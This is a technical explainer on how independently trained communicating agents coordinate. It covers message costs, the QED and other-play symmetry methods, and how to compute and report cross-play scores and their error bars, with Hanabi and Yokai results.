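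Message costs can also lower the maximum score. In another of van Rooy's examples, the only long expression means the common situation, so only the short expression can express the rare one. The pair earns 0.8 if the speaker always uses the short expression and the hearer always assumes the common situation, but 0.6 if the speaker keeps the short expression for the rare situation. The protocol with the highest payoff therefore never expresses the rare situation. Similarly, if message 2 costs more than 1.1 in the two-box game, the best policy is for the sender to always send message 1 and the receiver to always pick red, which succeeds in 75% of rounds.

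### Do people and networks find the cheap protocol?

When senders lose points for signalling, people mostly save the signal for the rarer state. De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2008), in *Economic Laboratory Experiment on Horn's rule*, had 114 participants play a game with two states, one occurring 75% of the time and the other 25%. The sender could send a single signal or stay silent. Each player gained 4 points if the receiver guessed the state correctly and lost 11 if the guess was wrong. In some games the sender also lost 2 points for each signal. Signalling only in the rare state then lost the sender an average of 0.5 points a round, compared with 1.5 for signalling only in the common state.

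In the standard version of the game, pairs used this cheaper protocol in 67% to 91% of rounds, depending on the session. When signalling was free, they used it in 19% to 88% of rounds, and their choice depended heavily on which games they had played before. In one session that began with free signals, pairs signalled the common state in 63% of rounds. After the experimenters introduced a cost, most pairs switched, and the cheaper protocol accounted for 67% of rounds. But pairs stayed together for 20 rounds in each game and could learn from their mistakes, so the experiment is evidence about which convention people settle on, not about how well strangers do at the first attempt.

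Neural networks don't communicate efficiently unless training pushes them to. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks on 1,000 inputs, using messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input appeared 13% of the time. The networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages, the reverse of the pattern in human languages. Chaabouni and colleagues trace this to two causes: long messages are easier for the listener to tell apart, and nothing in training penalized the speaker for length. When they added a length penalty, common inputs began to get shorter messages.

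The penalty may have to be fairly strong. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained agents to communicate the numbers one to five from pictures of dots. Some numbers were up to seven times as common as others in training, but the common ones did not get shorter messages. Mihai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an explicit penalty. However, their supplementary material lists a small length penalty for the agents in this test that used discrete symbols, so the penalty may have been too weak.

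Bullard and colleagues distinguish between terms added to a training objective and properties of the environment. Added terms are design decisions, and independently trained agents can't coordinate on them without further assumptions. A penalty that one laboratory adds to its training therefore won't necessarily help its agents communicate with another laboratory's agents. The energy that a movement takes, however, is part of the environment, so every designer's agents encounter it.

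### Several actions at the same cost

If the two-box game also has a message 3, with the same cost as message 2, either message can stand for the blue box. One training run may settle on 2 and another on 3, and both pairs earn the full 0.85. But when a sender that uses 3 is paired with a receiver that has only received 1 and 2, the receiver has not learned that 3 means blue. If it picks red, the pair fails whenever the target is blue. With runs evenly split between the two messages, average success in cross-play would be 87.5%.

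A receiver can avoid the problem by reading both 2 and 3 as blue, so that the sender can use either. Other-play produces this receiver if 2 and 3 are specified as interchangeable, because it then swaps them at random during training. The ceiling stays at 100%, since two groups of messages are enough for two intents.

The best possible success rate falls when a game has fewer cost levels than intents, because a group of messages that differ only in their labels can convey just one intent between strangers. With k cost levels, the maximum is the combined frequency of the k most common intents. For the five Zipf intents, three cost levels would allow 0.438 + 0.219 + 0.146 = 0.80. A single level, which includes the case where all messages are free, would allow 0.44.

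### Two tasks with five intents

Bullard and colleagues tested these ideas on two tasks, both with five intents whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. In the "no degeneracy" task, the sender has ten actions, each requiring a different amount of energy. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways to give the five intents different actions, and exactly one of them uses the least energy on average.

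The "energy degeneracy" task has 17 actions and five energy levels. One action uses the least energy, and the other 16 are split evenly among the remaining four levels. The most common intent should get the lowest-energy action. Each of the other four intents has four equally good actions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 equally good protocols that use one action for each intent.

The agents are about as simple as neural networks can be, with no hidden layers. The sender turns an intent into a probability for each action, and the receiver turns an action into a probability for each intent. Training raises the average of

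log p(correct intent) − 0.3 × energy cost,

with a small extra term that encourages exploration. The agents never receive a list of the costs and have to learn about them from the rewards. The reported score leaves energy out and is the average probability that the receiver gives to the true intent. It can therefore stay slightly below 1 even if the receiver's first choice is always right.

| Method | No degeneracy, self-play | No degeneracy, cross-play | Energy degeneracy, self-play | Energy degeneracy, cross-play |
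|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play, symmetries given | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the first task, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored only 0.42 with independently trained partners, even though the game has a single best protocol. Many runs never found it. A sender and receiver that settle early on a less efficient protocol are stuck in the same way as the pair using code Y. When Bullard and colleagues kept only the top 10% of policies, the cross-play score rose to 0.96. A designer can apply this filter alone, since it uses only the results of their own training.

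Filtering also raised the cross-play score on the second task, but only to 0.57. This is close to the score expected if every surviving run had found the right cost level for every intent. Two such runs always agree on the most common intent, which contributes 0.438. On each of the other intents, they pick the same one of four actions by chance a quarter of the time, so these intents together contribute 0.562 / 4 = 0.14. The total is 0.58, assuming that a receiver misreads the actions its own partner never used. Filtering removes the bad protocols, but the surviving runs can still differ because 256 protocols are equally good.

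Almost none of this is visible in the self-play scores. On the second task, filtering raised the self-play score only from 0.95 to 0.96 but more than doubled the cross-play score. A pair can understand each other almost perfectly with a wasteful protocol, and the score doesn't count the energy they use.

### Quasi-Equivalence Discovery

Other-play reached 0.93 on the harder task because the experimenters specified which actions were interchangeable. Bullard and colleagues' method, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED), has to discover this itself. Finding all of a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general. *A New Formalism* equates its difficulty with that of graph isomorphism, the problem of determining whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels.

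QED looks only for the symmetries that make good protocols incompatible, and it looks for them in the protocols. Since separate runs produce every relabelled copy of a good protocol equally often, comparing enough good runs should reveal the relabellings. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a list containing only the relabelling that changes nothing. Other-play with this list is the same as self-play.
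2. Train a set of sender-receiver pairs with other-play, using the current list.
3. For every two pairs i and j in the set, search for a relabelling φ of actions and observations that makes pair j behave like pair i.
4. Add φ to the list if the remaining difference between the two is small enough.
5. Compare the average cross-play and self-play scores of the set. If they are nearly equal, stop and return one of the pairs. Otherwise go back to step 2.

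The difference in steps 3 and 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

L(φ) = E [ Σₐ πᵢ(a | τ) log ( πᵢ(a | τ) / πⱼ(φ(a) | φ(τ)) ) ].

Here τ is what the agent has observed and done so far, and a is an action. L is zero when the relabelled policy gives the same probabilities as the other policy.

In the three-message version of the two-box game, suppose one run uses message 2 for blue and another uses message 3. In step 3, the algorithm finds that swapping 2 and 3 turns one protocol into the other. In the next round of training, it randomly swaps the two messages, and the receiver learns to read both as blue. The cross-play score then equals the self-play score, and the algorithm stops.

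QED matched other-play on both tasks without being given the symmetries. However, this test is easier than a real first meeting because all the pairs in a set train with the same list of relabellings. Designers working apart would each have to discover a list from their own runs. The correct list for these tasks is the same for everyone, so the result should still hold if every designer finds it. *Expected Return Symmetries*, a later method, also learns symmetries from trained policies, but is stricter in that each agent learns its own.

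### Removing the costs or the unequal frequencies

Bullard and colleagues repeated the harder task with free actions, with equally likely intents, and with both changes. The ceilings below follow from the arguments above, and the other numbers are QED's cross-play scores.

| | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Free actions | ceiling 0.20, QED 0.20 | ceiling 0.44, QED 0.27 |
| Costly actions | ceiling 0.20, QED 0.20 | ceiling 1.00, QED 0.93 |

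Communication between independently trained agents failed completely unless actions differed in cost and intents differed in frequency. If only the costs differ, the sender can distinguish actions by cost, but nothing determines which intent should get the lowest-cost action. All 5! = 120 ways of matching intents to cost levels are equally good. QED finds relabellings that connect them all, so it treats every action as interchangeable and its messages carry no information.

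QED's score of 0.27 with free actions and Zipf frequencies is lower than the 0.44 from always guessing the most common intent, because of how the agents are trained and scored. A receiver that learns nothing from the message gets the best training reward by giving each intent a probability equal to its frequency. It then gives the true intent an average probability of Σ p(g)² = 0.28, almost exactly the reported score. If the same receiver had to name one intent, it could name the most common one and be right 44% of the time.

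These agents perform just as badly with their training partners. This meets QED's stopping condition, so the algorithm returns a protocol that conveys nothing.

### Limits of the result

QED succeeded on a very small problem, with five intents, at most 17 actions and one action per message. Bullard and colleagues call the game an abstract stand-in for robots that have to move their bodies, and they leave continuous movement to future work. They had tried simulated bodies in an earlier study and found it hard to train agents that could learn such strategies.

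The argument also requires everyone to face similar costs and frequencies, but these need not be identical. Swapping two messages raises or lowers the average cost depending only on which intent is more common and which message costs less. Two robots with different motors would still arrive at the same protocol if they ranked the actions in the same order and found every intent worth expressing. Disagreement is more likely when two values are close. The fourth and fifth Zipf intents occur 10.9% and 8.8% of the time, and two designers with slightly different data might rank them differently. Their agents would then confuse these two intents every time, and success would fall from 100% to about 80%. Where messages have no useful costs, something else has to single out a protocol, such as a visual resemblance between a drawn message and its subject.

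QED can also learn the wrong symmetries. Suppose one run of the costly two-box game finds code X and another gets stuck in code Y. Swapping messages 1 and 2 turns Y into X exactly, so the divergence is zero and QED adds the swap to its list of symmetries. But the messages have different costs, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game. Other-play then exchanges the two messages at random, and the receiver can no longer learn anything from them. Bullard and colleagues warn that poor protocols can cause this error. QED compares how policies behave but not how well they score, so it needs all the runs it compares to be near-optimal.

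The main version of *Expected Return Symmetries* searches directly for relabellings that leave a good policy's reward as high as before. Swapping the messages in code X would lower the reward from 0.85 to 0.75, so an exact search would reject the swap. The method also works on much larger games, such as Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. Hanabi agents using it averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for other-play with the game's 120 symmetries supplied and 4.02 for self-play. All three groups scored about 24 with their training partners. The result depends heavily on the policies used to learn the symmetries, which the paper lists as a major limitation.

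A game the size of Hanabi has too many protocols to list, but the other-play objective gives an estimate of the highest possible cross-play score. The Hanabi agents scored 23.59 on average with copies of themselves relabelled by the learned symmetries, about two points more than they scored with one another. The gap suggests that some of the separately trained policies were still incompatible in ways those relabellings did not cover.

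Results are harder to interpret without such an estimate. *Expected Return Symmetries* also reports an experiment in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which agents cook together. The new method raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 and cut the gap between self-play and cross-play from about 156 points to 12, mostly because the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. It is unclear whether 15.8 is close to the best score that independently trained agents could reach in that kitchen or only a tenth of it.

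## Running a cross-play test and computing the scores

A cross-play test measures how far a learning rule gets from a game's chance score towards its ceiling. The basic procedure is short:

1. Fix the learning rule, including the network design, the length of training and any rule for discarding runs.
2. Train several sender-receiver pairs with it, each in its own run with its own random seed.
3. Freeze the networks, so that no agent learns anything during the test.
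4. Pair every sender with every receiver, and play enough rounds with each combination to measure its average reward.
5. Enter the results in a square table, the cross-play matrix, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver.
6. Average the diagonal to get the self-play score, and average all the other cells to get the cross-play score.

Let Xᵢⱼ be the average reward when the sender from run i plays with the receiver from run j. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formulas for S runs:

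self-play = (1/S) Σᵢ Xᵢᵢ

cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Xᵢⱼ

Self-play minus cross-play is the SP–XP gap. Any two runs meet in two cells of the matrix, because each run can supply either the sender or the receiver. Their joint score is the average over both role assignments:

XP(i, j) = ½ (Xᵢⱼ + Xⱼᵢ).

The two cells can differ. In the two-box game with a spare message 3, suppose sender i uses message 2 for the blue box and sender j uses 3. Receiver j reads both as blue, but receiver i reads 3 as red. Sender i and receiver j always succeed, while sender j and receiver i fail on every blue box, a quarter of all rounds. The joint score is 87.5%, and only the separate cells show that the problem is receiver i. More generally, a low row average points to a sender whose messages are misread by agents it wasn't trained with, and a low column average points to a receiver that makes mistakes with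 unfamiliar senders.

Some agents have to both speak and listen. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, note that a tester can make any two-player game symmetric by assigning the roles at random and letting each policy see which role it has. Each policy can then play either role, and the cells Xᵢⱼ and Xⱼᵢ are equal.

### Freezing the agents and playing the rounds

A frozen network outputs a probability for each action, so the tester has to decide whether the agent samples from these probabilities or always takes the most probable action. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both methods. Its training method keeps the agents' choices fairly random. At the strongest settings, taking the most probable action gave much higher scores than sampling in Hanabi and the kitchen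 game Overcooked, in both self-play and cross-play. Two papers that choose different methods can therefore report very different scores for the same agents.

A tester can also measure cross-play while training is still going on. In their 2020 experiments with simulated bodies, Bullard and colleagues plotted each sender's success with unfamiliar receivers alongside its success with its own partner. This is harmless as long as nobody uses the cross-play curve to decide when to stop, since a designer working alone would not have it. (They also trained a third-party observer on some senders before testing it on others, which is a different test.)

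Playing test rounds takes much less time than training. Forkel and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second to play 5,000 games of Hanabi, but more than 40 hours for one two-player training run. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games for each cell of their Hanabi matrices, while *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) used 100 episodes for each pairing. If the measure is a success rate, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) in each cell is up to 0.05 with 100 rounds and up to 0.005 with 10,000. In a small referential game, the tester can play every intent once instead of sampling.

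### Three protocols for four intents

Suppose a game has four equally likely intents and four free messages, and three training runs end in these protocols:

| | Intent 1 | Intent 2 | Intent 3 | Intent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | a | b | c | d |
| Protocol B | b | a | c | d |
| Protocol C | b | c | d | a |

Each receiver reads its own partner's messages perfectly. When sender A plays with receiver B, the receiver reads intents 3 and 4 correctly because both protocols use c and d for them. For intent 1, the sender sends a, which receiver B reads as intent 2. For intent 2, it sends b, which receiver B reads as intent 1. The pair therefore scores 0.5. A and C use different messages for every intent, so they score 0. B and C agree only that b means intent 1, so they score 0.25.

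| | Receiver A | Receiver B | Receiver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sender B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sender C | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The matrix is symmetric because these protocols are one-to-one, so the score is simply the share of intents on which two protocols agree. The self-play score is 1. The cross-play score is

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 6 = 0.25,

which is what a receiver would get by guessing. A tester who averaged the whole matrix by mistake would get 4.5/9 = 0.5 and conclude that strangers partly understand one another. The error shrinks as the matrix grows, because the diagonal is one cell in three here but only one in ten with ten runs.

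### How many runs

The average of exactly 0.25 for these three runs is partly luck. If all three had ended in protocol A, the same learning rule would have scored 1. The risk of such a misleading score is greatest when runs fall into a few distinct groups. In the two-box game, each run ends in code X or code Y with equal probability, so all S runs end in the same code with probability 2^(1 − S). That is 50% for two runs, 25% for three, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. When all runs end in the same code, the cross-play score equals the self-play score, so a faulty rule appears perfect.

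Detecting rare outcomes takes more runs. If one run in ten ends in a protocol that no other agent can read, the chance of seeing no such run is 59% with five runs, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

Wolski and colleagues found this kind of clustering in Yokai, a cooperative card game, where cross-play scores clustered around several separate values. They trained each version of their program eight times, and each run took up to nine hours. In one version, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If they had picked two of those eight runs at random, they would have missed the weaker agents 36% of the time. With three runs, they would have missed them 18% of the time.

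The learning rule determines what counts as one run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests other-play with tie-breaking, in which each designer keeps one of up to 32 trained policies. The experimenters therefore divided the 320 policies they trained for each game into ten separate sets of 32, so each matrix has ten rows. If the sets had overlapped, two "independent" designers could have submitted the same policy.

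Tuning raises a similar problem. If a researcher tries many settings and reports the highest cross-play score, part of that score is luck. Forkel and colleagues chose their best setting for two-player Hanabi in this way, then trained four new runs with it so that the final score came from runs that had not been used to choose the setting.

### Error bars when every run appears many times

The 90 off-diagonal cells from ten runs are not independent measurements. Each run supplies the sender for nine of these cells and the receiver for another nine, so one odd run affects 18 of them.

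Forkel and colleagues show that the off-diagonal average is still an unbiased estimate of the true cross-play score, but the usual error bar is wrong. Researchers commonly divide the variance of the off-diagonal cells by S(S − 1) and report the square root as the standard error, which would be correct only if the cells were independent.

Their alternative uses each run once. The tester trains 2m runs, divides them into m pairs that share no run, and computes the two-way score x_k = XP(i, j) for each pair k. The estimates are then the ordinary ones:

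mean = (1/m) Σ x_k

variance = 1/(m − 1) Σ (x_k − mean)²

standard error = √(variance / m)

Suppose that in a variant of the two-box game, 80% of runs end in code X and 20% in code Y. Two random runs then understand each other with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With ten runs, the off-diagonal average typically misses this value by about 0.16, but the common formula gives an error bar of about 0.05, less than a third of the typical error. An average over five disjoint pairs typically misses by about 0.21.

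The larger figure is correct for the five-pair average, which uses only ten of the 90 cells and is less precise than the full-matrix average. A tester can still report the full-matrix average and take its error bar from the disjoint pairs. This error bar errs on the side of being too wide, because averaging over every way of pairing the runs cannot be less precise than using one.

Wolski and colleagues use the disjoint-pair estimator, which corrects the error bar but doesn't change the expected mean. They add that testing each run against all the others gives weak runs a disproportionate number of pairings. If three of eight runs are weak, 18 of the 28 possible pairings include a weak run, but randomly dividing the runs into four disjoint pairs produces the same share on average.

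Forkel and colleagues use their own estimator for their graphs but the common one for their main Hanabi results, partly to match earlier papers and partly to save computing time. One of those results is a cross-play score of 15.45 ± 1.89 from four runs. Four runs fill 12 off-diagonal cells but make only two disjoint pairs, which is too few for a useful standard error, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than 1.89.

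Some papers print a standard deviation after the ± sign instead. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does this for simulated drivers from five runs, and labels it as such. Bullard and colleagues report 0.24 ± 0.217 for self-play agents that meet strangers in their harder task, where 0.217 is the spread across agent pairs. A standard deviation describes how much scores vary from one meeting to another. It does not shrink as the number of runs grows, so it is not the average's margin of error.

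### Whether to drop runs that fail

In some runs, the agents never learn the game and do badly even with their own partners. There are two reasons to discard runs whose self-play score is too low. Pairing their agents with strangers reveals little about private conventions, and a designer would notice the failure before releasing the agent and train another.

The filter then becomes part of the learning rule and has to be included in its description. Bullard and colleagues raised a cross-play score from 0.42 to 0.96 by training many pairs and keeping the top 10% of policies. The higher score applies to that whole procedure, so a designer who trains one pair and uses it should expect 0.42.

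Filtering can also hide how often a method fails completely. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies with 22 versions of one program, then discarded the 11 versions whose average self-play score was below 5. They wanted to know whether competent agents built from different code can cooperate, and the remaining scores are enough for that. But a programmer can't use those scores to estimate how likely a first attempt is to produce a competent agent.

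Filtering out agents by their cross-play scores is harder to defend. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, and reported each method's cross-play average both with and without the worst agent. For one method, removing that agent raised the average from 17.65 to 21.09. This took out 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells in the 12 × 12 matrix, so those cells must have averaged only about 0.45 out of 25 points. Yet the 12 agents averaged 24.09 in self-play, with so little variation that the discarded one must also have scored close to 24, which would have given its designer no reason to reject it.

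The second figure is still useful for diagnosis, because it shows that one run caused much of the loss. It doesn't estimate how well strangers will do, because about one designer in 12 would have released the agent from that run. Hu and colleagues print the two figures side by side.

Leaving failed runs in can distort the results too, especially if the tester divides cross-play by self-play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a similarity score of this kind to sort agents into groups:

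s(i, j) = (Xᵢⱼ + Xⱼᵢ) / (Xᵢᵢ + Xⱼⱼ).

Protocols A and B above get (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If two runs earn nothing with their own partners or with each other, the fraction is 0/0, and the paper sets it to 1 because both have failed in the same way. This makes sense for sorting, because it puts failed agents together, but it would be misleading as a measure of communication, since a learning rule that never worked would get a perfect score.

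### Message numbers that leak a convention

All the runs in a test normally use the same program, in which the messages have fixed numbers. This shared numbering can lead the runs to the same protocol, but real strangers would not have it. Suppose the program breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered message, so every run gives message a to intent 1, b to intent 2, and so on. Every run then ends in protocol A, and the cross-play score is 1. The tie-breaking rule would not help two companies that list the four messages in different orders.

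Randomly relabeling the messages between the sender and the receiver fixes the leak. With four free messages, the receiver can then only guess, and the leaky program's score falls from 1 to 0.25.

Treutlein and colleagues do this for any game whose symmetries the tester knows. For runs k and l, they estimate

E [ J(g₁(π⁽ᵏ⁾₁), g₂(π⁽ˡ⁾₂)) ],

where g₁ and g₂ are symmetries of the game, drawn at random and independently, and J is the expected reward as before. This is simpler than renumbering the game before each designer trains, and Treutlein and colleagues consider it a realistic substitute because their training methods should not depend on the labels.

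The tester must relabel only what is interchangeable. In the costly two-box game, agents from different runs earn 0.85 together if every run finds code X. If the tester swapped the two messages in half the rounds, a sender using code X would behave like one using code Y in those rounds, and the reward would be −0.25. The tester would then report an average of 0.30 for agents that understand each other perfectly.

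Relabelling also changes what the cells measure. In the example with protocols A, B and C, every off-diagonal cell becomes 0.25, because the 0.5 between A and B depended on a chance agreement about c and d. A relabelled diagonal cell estimates the other-play objective instead of giving the self-play score, so the tester needs to measure self-play separately, without relabelling.

### Averages that hide compatible groups

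Suppose six runs play the four-intent game, and three end in protocol A and three in protocol C. Of the 30 off-diagonal cells, 12 pair runs that share a protocol and score 1. The other 18 score 0. The average is 12/30 = 0.40, which is also what it would be if every pair succeeded 40% of the time. Sorting the rows and columns by protocol reveals the actual split as two solid blocks.

The two-stage lever game is a real example. The average score was −0.03 across runs, some of which had learned to repeat a successful lever and others to switch from it. To find the groups, Treutlein and colleagues played every combination of their 320 policies for 256 episodes. For each policy in turn, they compared its own expected return to its cross-play score with a member of an existing group. If the difference was below 0.6, they added the policy to that group. If it matched no group, they started a new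 one.

In the asymmetric lever game, where the average was 0.90, the same procedure found four groups, containing 44%, 21%, 19% and 16% of the policies. The largest group is about twice as large as any other, which the average alone would not show. Treutlein and colleagues point out that designers could agree to choose whichever plan their own training produces most often. This would not help in the two-stage game, where the groups are almost equal in size.

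Sriraman and colleagues describe two more general ways to find groups. One treats each row of the matrix as a profile of how an agent does with every partner, and puts agents with similar profiles together by spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by similarity. The other approximates the whole matrix as

X ≈ Z W Zᵀ,

where Z records how strongly each agent belongs to each convention, and W is a diagonal matrix with the reward that two followers of each convention earn together. With three runs in A and three in C, two conventions with a reward of 1 reproduce the matrix exactly.

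Both methods require the tester to choose the number of groups, although statistics computed from the matrix can guide the choice for clustering. Sriraman and colleagues developed them for symmetric games, where rows and columns contain the same information. In a referential game, a row describes a sender and a column describes a receiver, so the tester should combine the two first, as the similarity score s(i, j) does. No method neatly groups protocols that overlap, such as A and B.

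### Reporting the result

A reader needs enough information to tell a weak learning rule from a hard game or an unlucky sample. For the test of protocols A, B and C, a complete report would contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cross-play matrix | The nine cells |
| Average self-play score | 1.00 |
| Average cross-play score | 0.25 |
| Chance baseline | 0.25 |
| Attainable ceiling | 0.25 |
| Independent runs | 3 |
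| Filtering rule | None, all 3 runs kept |
| Relabelling | None |
| Standard error | Not available, since 3 runs make only one disjoint pair |

The tester can calculate the baseline and the ceiling before training any agents, because both follow from the intent frequencies and message costs. When Kim tests populations rather than single pairs, agents from one group play with agents from another, and each group counts as one independent run.

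The cross-play score in this game is already at the ceiling, so the gap of 0.75 between the two averages is not evidence of a fault in the learning rule. A researcher who wants a higher cross-play score has to change the game.

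## Choosing how different the test partners should be

A cross-play score depends on which partners the agent is tested with. In the tests described so far, most partners came from the same program as the agent and differed only in random seed. A tester can also choose partners with a different network, program or training method, or use a human partner.

| What differs | What the test can reveal | Main cost |
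|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Whether one program settles on the same conventions each time | One training run per partner |
| Network architecture | Whether that agreement depends on the design of the network | Several runs for each architecture |
| Implementation | Whether other programmers who follow the same learning rule would get compatible agents | Several versions of the program, each with its own runs |
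| Algorithm | Whether the agent can work with agents whose designers agreed on nothing | A collection of agents from other methods |
| Human partner | Whether people can work with the agent | Recruiting people, or modelling them from records of their play |

### Hanabi with other seeds and architectures

Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or rank in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. A hint is always literally true, but players can give it an extra meaning, such as "play your leftmost card".

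*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, reported that agents trained in separate runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. A year later, Hu and colleagues built their agents on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method for the game. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, one for every combination of four network architectures and three seeds. To apply other-play, they shuffled the card colours separately for each player. They also tried an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown.

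| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, while the cross-play scores range from almost nothing to nearly 90% of the maximum. In one pairing of SAD agents, the first used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play did, although it was not designed for play with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards and so rely less on private codes.

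Network architecture also mattered. Among the agents trained with other-play but without the auxiliary task, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Agents with more complicated networks developed different strategies and scored lower. If Hu and colleagues had tested only the simplest network, other-play alone would have looked like a nearly complete solution.

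The same paper mentions a self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. This score is not comparable with SAD's 2.52, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of varying the architecture. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists the agent as SAD with the auxiliary task, so the closest comparison is with that method's 17.65. Part of the remaining difference comes from selection, because Hu and colleagues downloaded this agent for a trial with people and picked it for its cross-play score.

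Results differ more between laboratories. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten SAD agents that differed only in seed, and these averaged 14.12 with one another. Hu and colleagues got 2.52. Their mix of architectures may explain part of the gap, but other details of the training must matter too, because their SAD agents failed even with partners that had the same architecture. Yu and colleagues also found that other-play lowered SAD's cross-play score from 14.12 to 11.35, whereas Hu and colleagues had found a large improvement. Which of two methods ranks higher can therefore depend on who trained the agents.

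### One learning rule in several implementations

Designers who agree on a learning rule still have to write their own programs. A test across seeds runs one program repeatedly, so it can't detect a mismatch caused by two programmers filling in the details differently. Ideally, several teams would each build the method from scratch, but Wolski and colleagues consider this too expensive. They approximated it by varying the details of a single program, a test they call cross-implementation cross-play.

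They tested other-play in the card game Yokai, with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) as the base algorithm. IPPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps. They began with three kinds of network, two with memory and one without, and two settings for how strongly training encourages exploration. They then varied details such as the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights, the number of layers and the discount factor.

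Training all 176 policies from the 22 implementations could take up to 1,584 hours, or 66 days, on one graphics processor. All 11 implementations that passed the self-play filter used networks with memory.

| Partners | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seed | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementation | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

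The agents lost only 0.04 points when the implementation changed. Given the intervals, the true loss could be as high as 0.33 points, or about 7%, if the two errors are roughly independent. That is still small compared with the losses in Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for other-play, a test across seeds is a reasonable substitute for one across implementations.

The study covers one game, one base algorithm and one learning rule. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning, the family of algorithms behind most Hanabi agents, or for other zero-shot methods. One team also wrote all 22 versions, varying the underlying algorithm but not the team's interpretation of other-play. Two teams that interpret the description of other-play differently might produce less compatible agents.

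Cross-play scores can depend heavily on a habit that all the runs happen to share, as a Hanabi experiment shows. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trained five agents with other-play, and they averaged 21.77 with one another. All five had learned to use hints about rank to tell a partner to play a card. The researchers then trained a similar agent with an extra reward for colour hints early in training, so it came to rely on colour instead. With this partner, the other-play agents averaged only 4.05. An extra reward is a bigger change than any that Wolski and colleagues made, but a separate team might plausibly introduce one to speed up learning.

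### Partners trained by other algorithms

Developers may not agree on a learning rule. In the 2018 and 2019 Hanabi competitions, the winning scores were 20.6 in the "Mirror" track, where agents played with copies of themselves, and 13.2 in the "Mixed" track, where they played with other agents. Lucas and Allen (2022) formalized the mixed version in *Any-Play* as inter-algorithm cross-play, an agent's average score with agents from all the other algorithms in a pool. They call the usual test intra-algorithm cross-play.

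They favor the new measure because an agent in the real world has no guarantee that its teammates come from the same algorithm, so a high score with such teammates may be of little use. To test this, they collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms. Other researchers supplied 104 of them, which saved most of the training, but playing every pairing 2,500 times still required almost 41 million games.

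The table gives results for five of the algorithms. Off-belief learning is designed to lead every run to the same policy, and Any-Play trains an agent with a partner that switches between many styles of play. The last column covers only partners trained with three algorithms that were not designed for play with unfamiliar agents.

| Training method | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Partners not built for strangers |
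|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and other-play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Of the nine algorithms, off-belief learning has the highest score when its agents are paired with each other and the lowest when they are paired with agents from other algorithms. Adding other-play to SAD with the auxiliary task raised the score within the algorithm by 4.4 points but did not raise the score with other algorithms. Across the nine, the correlation between the two scores was 0.24, but nine algorithms are too few to estimate a correlation well.

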